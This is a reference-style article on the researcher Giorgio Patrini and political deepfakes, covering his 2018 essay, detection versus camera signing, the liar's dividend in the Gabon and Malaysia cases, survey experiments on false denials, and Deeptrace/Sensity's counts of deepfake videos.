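# Giorgio Patrini on deepfakes in politics, disinformation and elections

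## Who Giorgio Patrini is, and the warning of 2018

Giorgio Patrini is a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur best known for work on deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In 2018 Patrini co-founded Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that detects deepfakes and counts those circulating online. It was renamed Sensity in 2020. Since 2018 Patrini has warned of two dangers to politics. Forged footage may deceive voters or governments, and the knowledge that forgeries exist may let people dismiss real footage as fake.

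Patrini came to the subject from academic research, after completing a doctorate at the Australian National University in 2016 with a thesis on weakly supervised learning (training a model when the labels on its data are incomplete or unreliable). Patrini then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Amsterdam, working on deep generative models, which produce new images or sounds that resemble their training data. Before Deeptrace, Patrini co-founded Waynaut, an internet mobility start-up, in 2012, and lastminute.com bought it in 2017, according to DLD's short profile, *Giorgio Patrini*. The Org's directory entry, *Giorgio Patrini*, lists Patrini at another company, Mystral.ai, since March 2023.

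Deeptrace sold deepfake detection, so Patrini had a commercial interest in the threat. In *Deepfakes*, a June 2019 feature in BBC Science Focus, Patrini and his business partner Francesco Cavalli named media companies as their first market, since journalists would want proof that a video was real or fake. They expected more customers once people realised that phone calls and video conferences could be faked too. That market grows as deepfakes appear more serious. Patrini's warnings may still be right, but the company's own figures are not enough to establish that. The figures are also not Patrini's alone, since Cavalli co-wrote the company's first report, of December 2018, and Henry Ajder is the first-named author of the 2019 report.

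### Terms and techniques

Amateurs made the first widely known face-swap videos, which appeared in November 2017 according to *Deepfakes and cheap fakes*. Journalists soon used the word deepfake for much more than face swaps. The *Snapshot Paper* (2019) on the British government's website uses it for any visual or audio content in which advanced software has changed how a person, object or environment appears. For politics, the most important sense is the narrower one, in which a deepfake shows a person saying or doing something that never happened. Synthetic media is the wider term for anything that AI has generated or altered, whether or not it is meant to deceive. A shallowfake, or cheapfake, needs no AI. It can be a video that someone has slowed down, cut misleadingly or posted out of context. Any of these can be used for disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to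 deceive people. In forensic analysis, experts or software examine a recording for traces of manipulation.

Two techniques dominated discussion in 2018. One was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two neural networks compete. The generator produces images, and the discriminator receives a mix of generated and real images and estimates how likely each is to be real. Training repeatedly adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until the generated images pass for photographs.

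The face swaps of 2017 relied on an older design, the autoencoder. An encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. To swap faces, a forger trains one encoder on pictures of two people, A and B, but gives each person a separate decoder. The shared encoder comes to represent what varies in the same way for both, such as pose, expression and lighting, while each decoder supplies one person's features. The forger then passes a video frame of A through the encoder and B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression. Popular accounts often attributed deepfakes to GANs instead, including BBC Science Focus and a 2018 post by WITNESS, a human-rights group that helps people use video as evidence. Patrini distinguished the two correctly in his own essay that spring.

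### The essay of March 2018

That essay, *Commoditisation of AI, digital forgery and the end of trust*, appeared on Patrini's personal website on 17 March 2018, with a University of Amsterdam address for replies. It uses "we" throughout and thanks seven colleagues for comments, so its arguments are better credited to the essay than to Patrini alone.

It begins in 1983 with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported a missile launch from Montana. Petrov thought it unlikely that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction, and he was right. It then moves to an imagined 2020, in which an anonymous source sends CNN a video of Kim Jong-un in a secure facility with his generals. Interpreters hear Kim demand a nuclear strike on the coming Day of the Sun, a North Korean national holiday. The video reaches the Oval Office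 within hours. Intelligence agencies cannot determine whether it is genuine, the president orders a preventive attack, and the war starts.

This forecast assumes a lot, since a president would have to go to war over a single clip of unknown origin. The essay later acknowledges that a government would have experts examine such footage and would check it by other means. The more serious concern is people who have no experts to consult and must judge a clip while scrolling through Facebook. The title refers to "commoditisation" because the essay is mostly about what happens when convincing forgery becomes cheap and ordinary.

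The essay gives two reasons for thinking machine learning different from Photoshop, which was decades old by 2018, and from the visual effects with which film studios had long been able to fake nearly anything. The first is that fakes took less effort to make, because cheap graphics processors, rented computing power, plentiful data and free code had put the tools within reach of people with little training. The second is that the fakes could be more realistic, above all in video and audio. A visual-effects artist has to work out by hand what makes a scene look right, whereas a learning algorithm arrives at it by comparing its output with real recordings. The essay predicted that states would have the technology first, and then "potentially every teenager from their basement". But its only examples of actual misuse were pornographic face swaps, which anyone could already make by following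 an online tutorial.

According to the essay, forged video is a far more serious threat than fake news. A reader can check a written story, or decide whether to trust the outlet that ran it. But by the essay's account, even an honest and reputable broadcaster offers no protection against forged video, because its journalists are no more likely than anyone else to recognise the fake. That is true if they only look at the picture, but they can also check it against other evidence. WITNESS described investigators at Bellingcat, Forensic Architecture and *The New York Times* who compared footage from several cameras and matched it to the layout of the place. A forger with one perfect clip would still lack the other angles. Such work takes time, though, and a newsroom that received an exclusive video of a closed meeting from an anonymous source, as in the Kim scenario, would have nothing to compare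 it with.

The essay then turns to the courts. If police trace a call in which a suspect's voice gives away details of a crime, it argues, the recording cannot be used as evidence unless forensic analysis can establish that it is authentic. Fabricated photographs could also reverse the presumption of innocence, because the accused would have to produce an alibi for each new picture while the accuser could easily make more. The essay takes further examples from the legal site Lawfare: officials who appear to take bribes, soldiers who appear to murder civilians, and false audio of American officials "admitting" to a plot overseas, timed to wreck a diplomatic initiative. More generally, it warns that citizens need information to hold power to account, and that if they argue over invented events, democratic institutions will survive in form only.

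### Will people learn suspicion?

The essay also gives an optimist's reply to all this. People once took a printed notice as official, because only governments and publishers could afford to print. When printing became cheap, they stopped believing a claim merely because it was in print. Viewers could likewise come to treat a video as Petrov treated the warning on the screen, as a report to weigh against everything else they know.

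The essay gives two answers to the optimist. The first is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and believe whatever fits one's existing views. People are less suspicious of claims that suit them, so a forged video of a politician will convince many of those who already loathe that politician. The comparison with print offers little reassurance, since people who know that printed claims can be false still believe the false ones they like.

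The second answer is subtler and has held up better than the war scenario. If everyone becomes sceptical by default, people will stop believing unlikely events even when they happen, and a wrongdoer need only call the evidence absurd. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a person can gain an advantage by calling genuine evidence fake, which is now known as the liar's dividend. WITNESS listed the same danger that summer, with perpetrators caught on film reflexively saying "That's a deepfake". The essay's example, a February 2018 post in which Donald Trump quotes a lawyer who found the claims of collusion with Russia "implausible", is weaker than the idea because no video was in dispute. Politicians could already deny things without deepfakes, and no one had yet shown that deepfakes would make denial easier or more effective. The first serious cases came within about a year, in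 Gabon and Malaysia.

Suspicion of video protects people from forgeries, but it also helps liars dismiss real evidence. Patrini did not always mention both effects. In 2019 he told BBC Science Focus that people need to "rewire ourselves to stop believing that a video is the truth", and that it might take catastrophic events in the news to get there. He was offering the optimist's remedy without mentioning the drawback that the essay had described a year earlier.

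### Two remedies borrowed from banknotes

Governments print banknotes with features that are hard to copy, such as holograms and watermarks, and shopkeepers test suspect notes with an iodine pen. The essay discusses possible digital counterparts to both protections.

The counterpart to the hologram is a digital signature made inside the camera. The camera stores a secret number, the private key, in its hardware and uses it to compute a signature from each video file it records. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this camera produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, because changing the content makes the check fail. The result is close to a mathematical proof, unlike the output of a detector.

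The essay states the assumptions behind the proof. An adversary with access to the camera might tamper with it and extract the key. Users must also trust the infrastructure that certifies which key belongs to which device. Harmless edits, such as cropping or brightening, break the signature just as forgery does, and in 2018 the essay listed signatures that survive such edits as an open problem. The biggest problem is unsigned video, which may be fake or may come from an old phone. Viewers can't rule out either until practically every recording device signs its output. The essay mentions a proposal to log each file's fingerprint, time and perhaps location in a public ledger, but calls its practicality unclear. It does not mention that a signing camera pointed at a screen will sign whatever the screen shows.

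WITNESS (2018) also considered the same idea in a survey of remedies that July, pointing to apps such as ProofMode and TruePic, which already attached verifiable data at the moment of capture. It wanted any such system to protect the privacy of the people behind the camera and avoid adding to the risks they face.

Trained detectors are the counterpart to the iodine pen. They rest on the hypothesis that forgery leaves traces which people miss and a machine can find. A defender gathers genuine recordings, runs every forgery tool available online to produce fakes, and trains a network to tell the two apart. The great advantage over signatures is that this works on footage from any device, signed or not. But a detector can only give a probability that footage is fake. The forger may use a method that the defender has never seen, or add adversarial changes, which are small alterations to the pixels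 chosen to make the detector fail. Every detector therefore eventually stops working unless someone keeps updating it. The essay cites 2017 work by Carlini and Wagner as showing that an attacker who knows a detector can fool it, though the detectors in that work looked for adversarial changes to an image, whether or not it was a forgery.

To the objection that this is an endless arms race, the essay replies that all computer security is one, and that nobody gives up antivirus software because of it. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that misses a virus can repair the damage the next day, while a forged clip released on the eve of a vote may have swayed voters before any detector has run. BBC Science Focus made a similar point about fakes that spread within minutes.

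On balance, the essay recommends detection as "the first step for a systematic solution", and Patrini co-founded a company to sell detection the same year. In the 2019 interview, he stated plainly that any algorithm used to manipulate images leaves geometric patterns behind, which the essay had offered as a hypothesis.

### The weekend experiment

The essay's evidence was a small test run over a weekend. It used 450 frontal photographs of about 27 people from a 1999 collection at Caltech. A free program swapped faces between different pictures of the same person, which made the fakes unusually hard to spot. The detector was an ensemble of ten neural networks, trained on 520 images and tested on people who were not in the training images. It correctly classified 84.7 per cent of 170 test images, half real and half fake, and caught 84.7 per cent of a further 820 fakes.

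Ten volunteers then judged 20 of the test pictures. At the reduced size that the detector worked with, the five who knew some machine learning or computer vision scored 57 per cent and the other five 48 per cent, about what guessing would produce. At full size the scores rose to 87 and 63 per cent. The manipulation was therefore "imperceptible to the human eye", as the essay's summary describes it, only in the shrunken pictures, and at full size the informed volunteers slightly outdid the detector. Part of the volunteers' gain may have come from practice, since they were seeing the same 20 pictures for the second time. The essay acknowledges all this, calls the test a proof of concept, and says adversarial changes would probably have drastically lowered the detector's confidence.

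The detector would also raise mostly false alarms where fakes are rare, despite its success rate of 85 per cent. The two results together imply that it wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of genuine pictures. If one picture in a hundred were fake, among 10,000 pictures it would catch about 85 fakes and wrongly flag some 1,500 real ones. A politician could use a false alarm like this to disown a real recording.

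Some cameras and phones now digitally sign what they record, yet *Signing Right Away* (2025) still describes a "persistent neglect" of hardware security in imaging devices. *Origin Lens* (2026) combines cryptographic checks of an image's origin with AI detection on a phone, so that it doesn't rely on either alone. Detectors still perform poorly on unfamiliar footage. In *Spotting tell-tale visual artifacts in face swapping videos*, networks that did excellently on footage from a familiar source had significant difficulty recognising the flaws around partly covered faces in a different collection.

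## How real footage comes to be dismissed as fake

Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2018), a paper dated 14 July that the *California Law Review* later published. They had already described the danger in a Lawfare post that February, writing that awareness of deepfakes might offer people "a ready excuse to disregard unwelcome evidence". Patrini's essay, which drew on that post, appeared that March.

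The public first learns from news reports, demonstrations and expert warnings that software can forge convincing video. Then a genuine recording appears that embarrasses someone, or a strange one that nobody can explain. Someone with a reason to discredit it calls it a deepfake, which takes no technical skill. Viewers can no longer reject that claim without considering it, and those who wanted to disbelieve the recording now have grounds to do so. No one has a test that can settle whether the recording is real before it has had its political effect.

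Chesney and Citron write in *Deep Fakes* that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes". On their account, anyone who warns about deepfakes, including Patrini, is in an awkward position, because each warning also makes a false denial a little more believable. The paper also describes how a guilty person might forge a recording that seems to contradict a true accusation. This is riskier than a bare denial because someone may expose the forgery.

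Deeptrace gave technical advice on two political crises that seemed to fit this pattern, as Ajder, Patrini and colleagues report in *The State of Deepfakes* (2019).

### Gabon: the president's New Year address

President Ali Bongo of Gabon left the country in October 2018 for medical treatment and did not appear in public for months. The government released a few pictures and a silent video, but explained little until 9 December, when the vice president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke. By then, some people thought he was dead. According to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the "Deepfake" Video* (2019), critics also saw a motive for a cover-up. The Bongo family had held the presidency since 1967, and the constitution required an election within 60 days if Bongo were found unfit.

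The government then released a video of Bongo giving the customary New Year's address. His right arm hardly moved and he mumbled some of his words. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against Bongo in the previous two elections, called it a deepfake. He said the eyes moved out of time with the jaw and the face seemed to combine parts of several others. Critics on Twitter noticed that Bongo blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate.

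Experts could not say for certain whether the video of Bongo was a deepfake. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics then at Dartmouth College, told Mother Jones that Bongo's speech and appearance did not match other videos of him and that something looked wrong, but would not give a definite verdict. Deeptrace did not believe the video was a deepfake, but could not be certain. In September 2019, Ajder and colleagues wrote that later forensic analysis had found no signs of manipulation, but they did not name the analysts. According to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery most probably explain Bongo's appearance. Marc Ona Essangui, a Gabonese activist, thought the government was hiding how ill Bongo was, but he also thought that the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the differences.

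A week after the broadcast, soldiers went on state radio to announce a coup, which quickly failed. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to govern, DW reported. In a statement quoted in Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*, the plotters condemned those who were putting on show "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". The soldiers were therefore treating the video as real, since they were complaining that others were using the sick man it showed.

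This weakens the best-known version of the story. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) says that the mere idea of deepfakes was enough to speed up Gabon's unravelling. Rumours of a deepfake may have added to the unrest before the coup, but the plotters' statements contain no evidence of it. The president was obviously ill and officials had been silent for months, so the plotters could have made much the same argument if nobody had ever heard of deepfakes.

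Gabon is also an imperfect example of the liar's dividend, because the people who called the video fake were not trying to escape blame for anything. They distrusted a recording from a government that had kept them uninformed and that went on punishing people who reported on the president's health. According to Internet Without Borders, the government censored critical news sites, withdrew the accreditation of Radio France International's correspondent and threatened Bloomberg with legal action. With so little reporting to go on, people had good reason to search a two-minute video for clues.

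The rumours continued after Bongo returned to public life. He attended a parade in August 2019, but that December Julie Owono, the head of Internet Without Borders, said that people were still considering whether an impersonator was running the country, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019). Simon Adler (2019) reported for Radiolab that opponents abroad used the uncertainty to taunt the president with tweets and videos. Bongo remained in office until 2023, when officers overthrew him after a disputed re-election (PRNigeria, 2023).

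### Malaysia: the minister and the sex tape

In June 2019 a sex video circulated in Malaysia that was said to show Azmin Ali, the minister of economic affairs, with a male aide to a rival minister. Sex between men is a crime in Malaysia, and courts had jailed politicians for it in contested cases. The aide said the video was real, and police arrested him. Azmin and his supporters, including the prime minister, said that it was a realistic deepfake made to wreck his career. International experts found no signs of manipulation, according to Ajder and colleagues. In mid-August, Ajder and colleagues still did not know whether Azmin would face charges. He became a senior minister in a new government in March 2020.

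This case looks more like the liar's dividend, since the man who called the recording fake had the most to lose from it, but an innocent man would have said the same. The forensic result does not settle whether he was lying, because the software checks whether someone has altered the picture and cannot establish who is in it. An unaltered video could show Azmin or another man who resembles him. In Gabon, too, a clean result could count against a deepfake but could not rule out an impersonator, as some people suspected.

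### Why a clean result is not proof

Even on the narrower matter of whether a video is a deepfake, "no signs found" is weaker than it sounds. An invented example, which describes no real product, shows why. Suppose that a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real videos. Suppose also that, before the test, a video is as likely to be fake as real. The detector does not flag it. The probability that the video is real is then:

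(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.90

Among 1,000 real videos and 1,000 fakes, the detector would pass 950 real ones and 100 fakes, so about one in ten of the videos that passed would be fake. Passing the detector is useful evidence that a video is real, but a politician, or a politician's enemies, can still insist that a particular video is one of the fakes it missed.

The answer also depends on what a person believed beforehand. Someone who had put the chance of a fake at 10 per cent would end up almost 99 per cent sure that the video was real, while a committed opponent who had put it at 90 per cent would end up only about 51 per cent sure. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same test. Many people in Gabon had good reason to distrust the government, so a clean result would have left many of them in doubt.

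If the detector caught only half the fakes made by an unfamiliar method, an unflagged video that was equally likely to be real or fake before the test would have about a 66 per cent chance of being real. Heavy compression in poor copies can also hide the traces that a detector looks for, as Internet Without Borders pointed out about the Bongo video. Checking a video against other evidence helps, but may take too long to influence political events. The attempted coup came a week after Bongo's address, and Mother Jones published the experts' inconclusive opinions in March.

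Even specialists can't always determine whether a recording is real. WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which helps journalists and human-rights defenders check disputed recordings. According to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*, WITNESS director Sam Gregory has described both real content that people dismissed as AI-generated and recordings that nobody could definitively verify.

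### What Patrini claimed, and what the press made of it

Patrini alone signed the foreword to the 2019 report and also published it on his website as *Mapping the deepfake landscape* (2019). In it he calls Gabon and Malaysia "landmark cases" and possibly the most powerful indications of how deepfakes are "already destabilizing political processes". He does not mention that analysts had found no sign of manipulation in either video. He also links deepfakes to "a political smear campaign", which was how Azmin's side described the tape. Someone reading only the foreword would probably conclude that both videos were fake.

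In the report's closing remarks, Patrini and his three co-authors make a narrower claim: "Awareness of deepfakes alone is destabilizing political processes". The evidence supports this better, though still not fully, given what the plotters in Gabon said. The two versions may reflect careless wording more than disagreement, since people often use "deepfakes" for the whole phenomenon, including rumours. The main text has the same inconsistency. It says deepfakes "played a significant role" in both crises, then in the next sentence blames growing awareness of them. But the distinction matters in a foreword that promises to cut through "some of the hyperbole". If forgeries are destabilising politics, the obvious remedy is detection, which Deeptrace sold. For the reasons above, a detector helps much less against a baseless accusation of forgery.

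Agence France-Presse brought the foreword's version to newspapers. Its story, which The Jakarta Post published on 8 October as *Porn, politics are key targets in 'deepfakes'* (2019), quoted Patrini on destabilised politics. It left out the forensic findings and described the cases in Gabon and Malaysia as "targeting political leaders". That description is especially odd for Gabon, where the president's own government had released the video.

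Two days later MIT Technology Review reported that analysts had never found any alterations in the Bongo video. It also quoted Henry Ajder, who said that for the time being the "more tangible threat" was that people could invoke the idea of deepfakes to make the real appear fake. That judgement should be credited to Ajder rather than to Deeptrace or Patrini. Patrini had made a related point in his 2018 essay, but did not rank the two dangers. The Conference's description of his August 2019 talk in Malmö focused on increasingly refined manipulation and did not mention false denials. In November 2020 he gave a talk at Georgetown Law called "Deepfaking evidence", a title that could cover either danger.

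The dramatic account of events in Gabon has persisted. MIT kept it in the title of a page whose text reports that forensic analysis did not reveal a deepfake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) also write in *The Liar's Dividend* that an allegation of a deepfake helped spur the coup attempt, though their own research tests the idea of a liar's dividend with better evidence than anecdotes.

### Do politicians gain by crying fake?

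Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five online survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 American adults in all. Each participant was shown one of four real scandals over a politician's insensitive or embarrassing remarks, two involving Democrats and two involving Republicans. The researchers chose politicians who were no longer in office or running for it, so that the surveys would not affect a real vote. In two of the surveys, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a text based on its transcript.

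The researchers then randomly varied how the politician responded. In most of the surveys, some participants saw no response, and others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that falsely dismissed the story as misinformation or the video as a deepfake. One version of the statement suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

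Politicians gained support by falsely dismissing written stories. Averaged across four surveys, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21, where researchers in the field consider 0.1 small and 0.2 medium. In the first survey, 44 per cent of those who read the story with no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read one of the false claims. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable to the politician.

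Video was much harder to deny. Two claims were each tested in two surveys, and in three of the four tests, calling a genuine video a deepfake brought no detectable gain. The exception came in November 2022, when the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had dropped from 22 to 8 per cent by then. The survey also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and used a different pool of participants.

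Chesney and Citron's theory would favour the first reason, since they expected denials to work better as awareness grew. Yet the appeal to uncertainty, which comes closest to the mechanism they described, failed against video in both surveys. Only the claim that invited people to take sides worked, and only once. This result fits party loyalty at least as well as it fits a loss of public trust in video. The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison between text and video. Participants who watched the video read that someone had made a deepfake, while those who read the text read only that the story was false, which may be easier to believe.

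It is also unclear how much a claim of fakery adds to an ordinary denial. One survey of 2,996 people, all of whom read a written story, compared an apology, a flat denial and a claim of misinformation. The claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also did slightly better than the flat denial, but that difference could be due to chance. Politicians who lie may therefore gain little more than they did before anyone had heard of deepfakes. Alternatively, widespread distrust may now help every kind of denial, but the survey could not test this.

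The extra support did not always come from disbelief. When the last survey asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, 44 per cent of those who saw no response believed it, compared with 36 and 35 per cent of those who saw one of the two false claims. Earlier surveys, with vaguer questions, had found no reliable drop in belief. Some people may have liked a politician better for fighting back while still thinking the story true. The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, though few participants trusted it to begin with. The researchers also found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

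These results make the broadest warnings about video look premature, at least for the United States up to 2022. Convincing synthetic video has since become far easier to make, and a single survey response cannot show what happens when a leader repeats a denial for months. The experiments also measured only public support. Gregory told MIT Technology Review that citizens in Brazil worried that a video of a police officer killing a civilian would no longer be enough to start an investigation. Officials could use the claim that such a video is fake as an excuse not to investigate, even if the public didn't believe it.

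## How many political deepfakes the company found

Politicians appeared in very few of the deepfakes that Deeptrace, later called Sensity, counted. The company published totals from 2018 to 2021, and in both 2019 and 2020 at least nine in ten of the videos were pornographic. But it mostly found videos whose makers openly presented them as deepfakes, so its totals are a poor measure of forgeries meant to deceive.

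In its first count, in December 2018, the company found 7,964 videos. Patrini and Francesco Cavalli published *The State of Deepfakes, 2018: Reality Under Attack* that month, according to Patrini's own list of publications. The better-known 2019 report explains in an appendix how its four authors made the second count.

### How the 2019 count worked

Ajder and colleagues collected their figures in June and July 2019 and searched differently on each kind of site. On the ten most popular pornography sites, they entered "deepfake" or "deepfakes" in the site's own search box and recorded how many videos it returned. One site had blocked the word, so they searched it by hand. Through Google and links on forums, they also found nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography. Two of these may have hosted some videos made without AI, which the researchers included.

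A YouTube search for "deepfake" brings up many videos that only discuss deepfakes, so the authors looked at channels that published mainly or only deepfakes. They searched Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion by keyword, and checked every non-pornographic video by hand. They don't describe checking the search results from mainstream pornography sites this way, or removing copies of a video posted in several places.

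The total was 14,678 videos, up 6,714 (84 per cent) from December 2018, though the report calls the rise "almost 100%". Part of the rise could come from better searching, since the appendix does not show whether the earlier count covered the same sites. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told CNN (2019) that the number was "growing significantly" but not yet exponentially.

### About 75 videos of politicians

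Ajder and colleagues give no total for political deepfakes, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. They found 13,254 videos on the dedicated pornography sites and 802 on the mainstream ones, together 96 per cent of the total. That leaves:

14,678 − 13,254 − 802 = 622

The authors also studied who appeared in the videos on 14 YouTube channels. Entertainers made up 81 per cent of the subjects, politicians 12 per cent, people in news and media 5 per cent and business owners 2 per cent. If politicians had the same share in all 622 videos, the number showing a politician would be:

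0.12 × 622 ≈ 75

That is about one in every 200 videos the company counted. The estimate is rough because the 14 channels may not resemble the other sources, and because 12 per cent is a share of people, some of whom may appear in more videos than others. The authors identified people mostly from video titles and looked up their professions in Wikidata, a public database. They do not explain how they classed someone with several professions, such as Donald Trump. Even if all 622 videos had shown politicians, they would have been only 4 per cent of the total. On the five pornography sites the authors studied closely, 99 per cent of the subjects were entertainers and the rest worked in news and media.

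Many of the roughly 75 deepfakes were probably satire or art. One of the report's examples is a video by BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele in which a fake Barack Obama warns about deepfakes. Another is Spectre, an art project in which Trump, Mark Zuckerberg and Kim Kardashian seem to say that collecting personal data has brought them power or wealth. CNN reported that Patrini's team considered the deepfakes on sites such as YouTube and Reddit "fairly innocuous".

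The report contains no confirmed case of a deepfake made to deceive voters. Experts had found no sign of manipulation in the videos from Gabon and Malaysia, and Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, said it was "only a matter of time" before someone used deepfakes to try to manipulate an election. The closest case was a LinkedIn profile for "Katie Jones", a supposed think-tank researcher with a computer-generated face. The profile had connected with government staff, and experts suspected a foreign spying operation, but the picture did not show a real person.

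Face swapping, the usual technique, was poorly suited to political forgery. In 2020 Patrini estimated that at least 99 per cent of the videos his company found were face swaps (Walter, 2020, *Deepfakes*, Discover magazine). A face swap supplies only a face, so a forger who wants to fake a politician's confession still needs a body, a performance and a voice. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics researcher, said in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that the prevalence of face swaps limited the damage "to a certain extent". He was more worried about software that would let a forger control a person's whole body like a puppet. Ajder told Croft (2019), in *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket*, that indistinguishable deepfakes had not yet arrived "on a large scale".

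### The figures for 2020

The Hindu reported that the total had reached 49,081 by June 2020, double the January figure. About 95 per cent of the videos identified since July 2019 mainly targeted people in film, fashion, sport and the media, and about 5 per cent targeted everyone else, including politicians. *Deepfake pornography as a male gaze on fan culture* (2022) lists Ajder as the sole author of the company's June snapshot, so these statistics should not be credited to Patrini without qualification.

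That October, Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes and the 2020 United States election* (2020) quoted Sensity's figures for the sectors that deepfakes targeted: entertainment 63.9 per cent, fashion 20.4 per cent and politics 4.5 per cent. The politics figure is not directly comparable with the previous year's 12 per cent, which came only from non-pornographic YouTube channels. The sector figures evidently include pornography, since Malwarebytes uses it to explain entertainment's high share.

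The 4.5 per cent figure also cannot safely be converted into a number of videos, because Malwarebytes does not specify whether it is a share of videos or of people. Applied to the June total, it would give about 2,200 videos. But if it is a share of people, a politician who appeared in one parody would count as much as an actress who appeared in a hundred pornographic videos. In 2019, each of the ten women most often targeted by deepfake pornography appeared in more than a hundred such videos.

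Patrini's update, *The State of Deepfakes, 2020: Updates on Statistics and Trends*, followed in March 2021, and his publication list gives no co-author. *DDD (Digital Data Deception) Technology Watch Newsletter* (Altuncu, Franqueira and colleagues, 2021) gives the company's total for December 2020 as 85,047 videos, up 968 per cent in two years. New Zealand's Classification Office cites Sensity's estimate that 90 to 95 per cent were pornographic.

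| Date of count | Videos found | Authors of the company's publication |
|---|---:|---|
| December 2018 | 7,964 | Patrini and Cavalli |
| June and July 2019 | 14,678 | Ajder, Patrini, Cavalli and Cullen |
| June 2020 | 49,081 | Ajder |
| December 2020 | 85,047 | Patrini |

By those percentages, between about 4,250 and 8,500 of the videos were non-pornographic at the end of 2020. If politicians still made up 12 per cent of the subjects, roughly 500 to 1,000 videos would have been political, or about 1 per cent of the total. This estimate is less reliable than the one for 2019 because it applies an old percentage from 14 channels to a much larger collection. Still, political deepfakes could have multiplied several times while remaining a tiny share of the whole.

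Researchers outside the company also found small but growing numbers of political deepfakes. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023) reports that political deepfakes in its sample rose from 4 in 2018 to 123 in 2022, a "staggering growth of 2,975%". The percentage is so high partly because the 2018 count was so low. The sample contained 428 political deepfakes in all, and about 300 showed presidents, prime ministers, kings and similarly powerful people.

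### How others used the figures

Other writers sometimes overstated the company's figures or changed their meaning. In a World Economic Forum article, Letzing (2021) wrote that the number of deepfake videos was growing by about 900 per cent a year. Sensity's totals took two years to rise by slightly more than that, or about 227 per cent a year. At 900 per cent a year, the 7,964 videos of December 2018 would have become almost 800,000 by December 2020.

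Few alternative figures existed. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) still found little primary academic research on how often the public encountered deepfakes, and only news and industry reports on who made them. It quotes another company, Home Security Heroes, which counted 95,820 videos in 2023 and reported a rise of 550 per cent since 2019. That percentage fits Deeptrace's 2019 total as the starting point, but the 2023 count is only 13 per cent higher than Sensity's total for December 2020. The tools became much easier to use between those two counts, so such a small rise probably means the two companies counted different things.

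The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still relied on the 2019 study and described the 12 per cent on YouTube as female politicians. The original figure covers politicians of either sex, and 61 per cent of the subjects on those channels were men. The report's description wrongly implies that the company measured the targeting of women in politics.

### What the company could not count

A forger trying to deceive voters has no reason to put "deepfake" in a video's title or post it on a channel devoted to deepfakes. Deeptrace's searches were good at finding hobbyists, satirists and pornographers, who often wanted people to know how they had made their videos. A convincing fake that nobody had exposed would not have appeared in the total. The small number of political videos is therefore good evidence that political deepfakes were a minor genre in 2019, but much weaker evidence that political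 deception was rare.

All the sources for Deeptrace's 2019 count were also in English. Ajder acknowledged this to IEEE Spectrum and said the team had largely skipped the dark web because it was so hard to search. The count did not cover private messages either, though altered videos can reach many voters that way. Shortly before the Delhi election of February 2020, two altered videos of Manoj Tiwari, a local leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party, circulated in 5,800 WhatsApp groups. In them he spoke English and Haryanvi, a language of northern India, and asked people to vote for his party. The Hindu, citing Vice, put the audience at 15 million voters. At the time, WhatsApp limited groups to 256 members, so the groups could have held at most about 1.5 million people, and reaching 15 million would have required a great deal of forwarding.

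The company counted only videos, so its figures also left out audio. A phone call made with a cloned voice may leave no recording to count. Ajder and colleagues describe a British energy firm that lost $243,000 after a caller imitated the head of its parent company, but nobody had released a recording that could show whether the voice was synthetic. The same problem would arise with a fake call to a voter or a party official.

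A total also counts a video that ten people watched the same as one that millions watched. In May 2019 someone slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. Deeptrace rightly classed the video as a shallowfake, not a deepfake. It had more than 6.3 million views by the end of July, according to Ajder and colleagues. On one popular Facebook page it gained over 2.2 million views in 48 hours, and commenters called Pelosi "drunk". California then banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election. Legislators wrote the law in response to the Pelosi video, according to Biometric Update's *Harmful application of deepfakes 'growing rapidly online,' new report warns*.

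In November 2018 the White House press secretary shared another shallowfake, sped-up footage that made the CNN reporter Jim Acosta appear to push an intern's arm away aggressively. The White House withdrew his press pass, citing his behaviour, and restored it about two weeks later, after journalists had exposed the editing.

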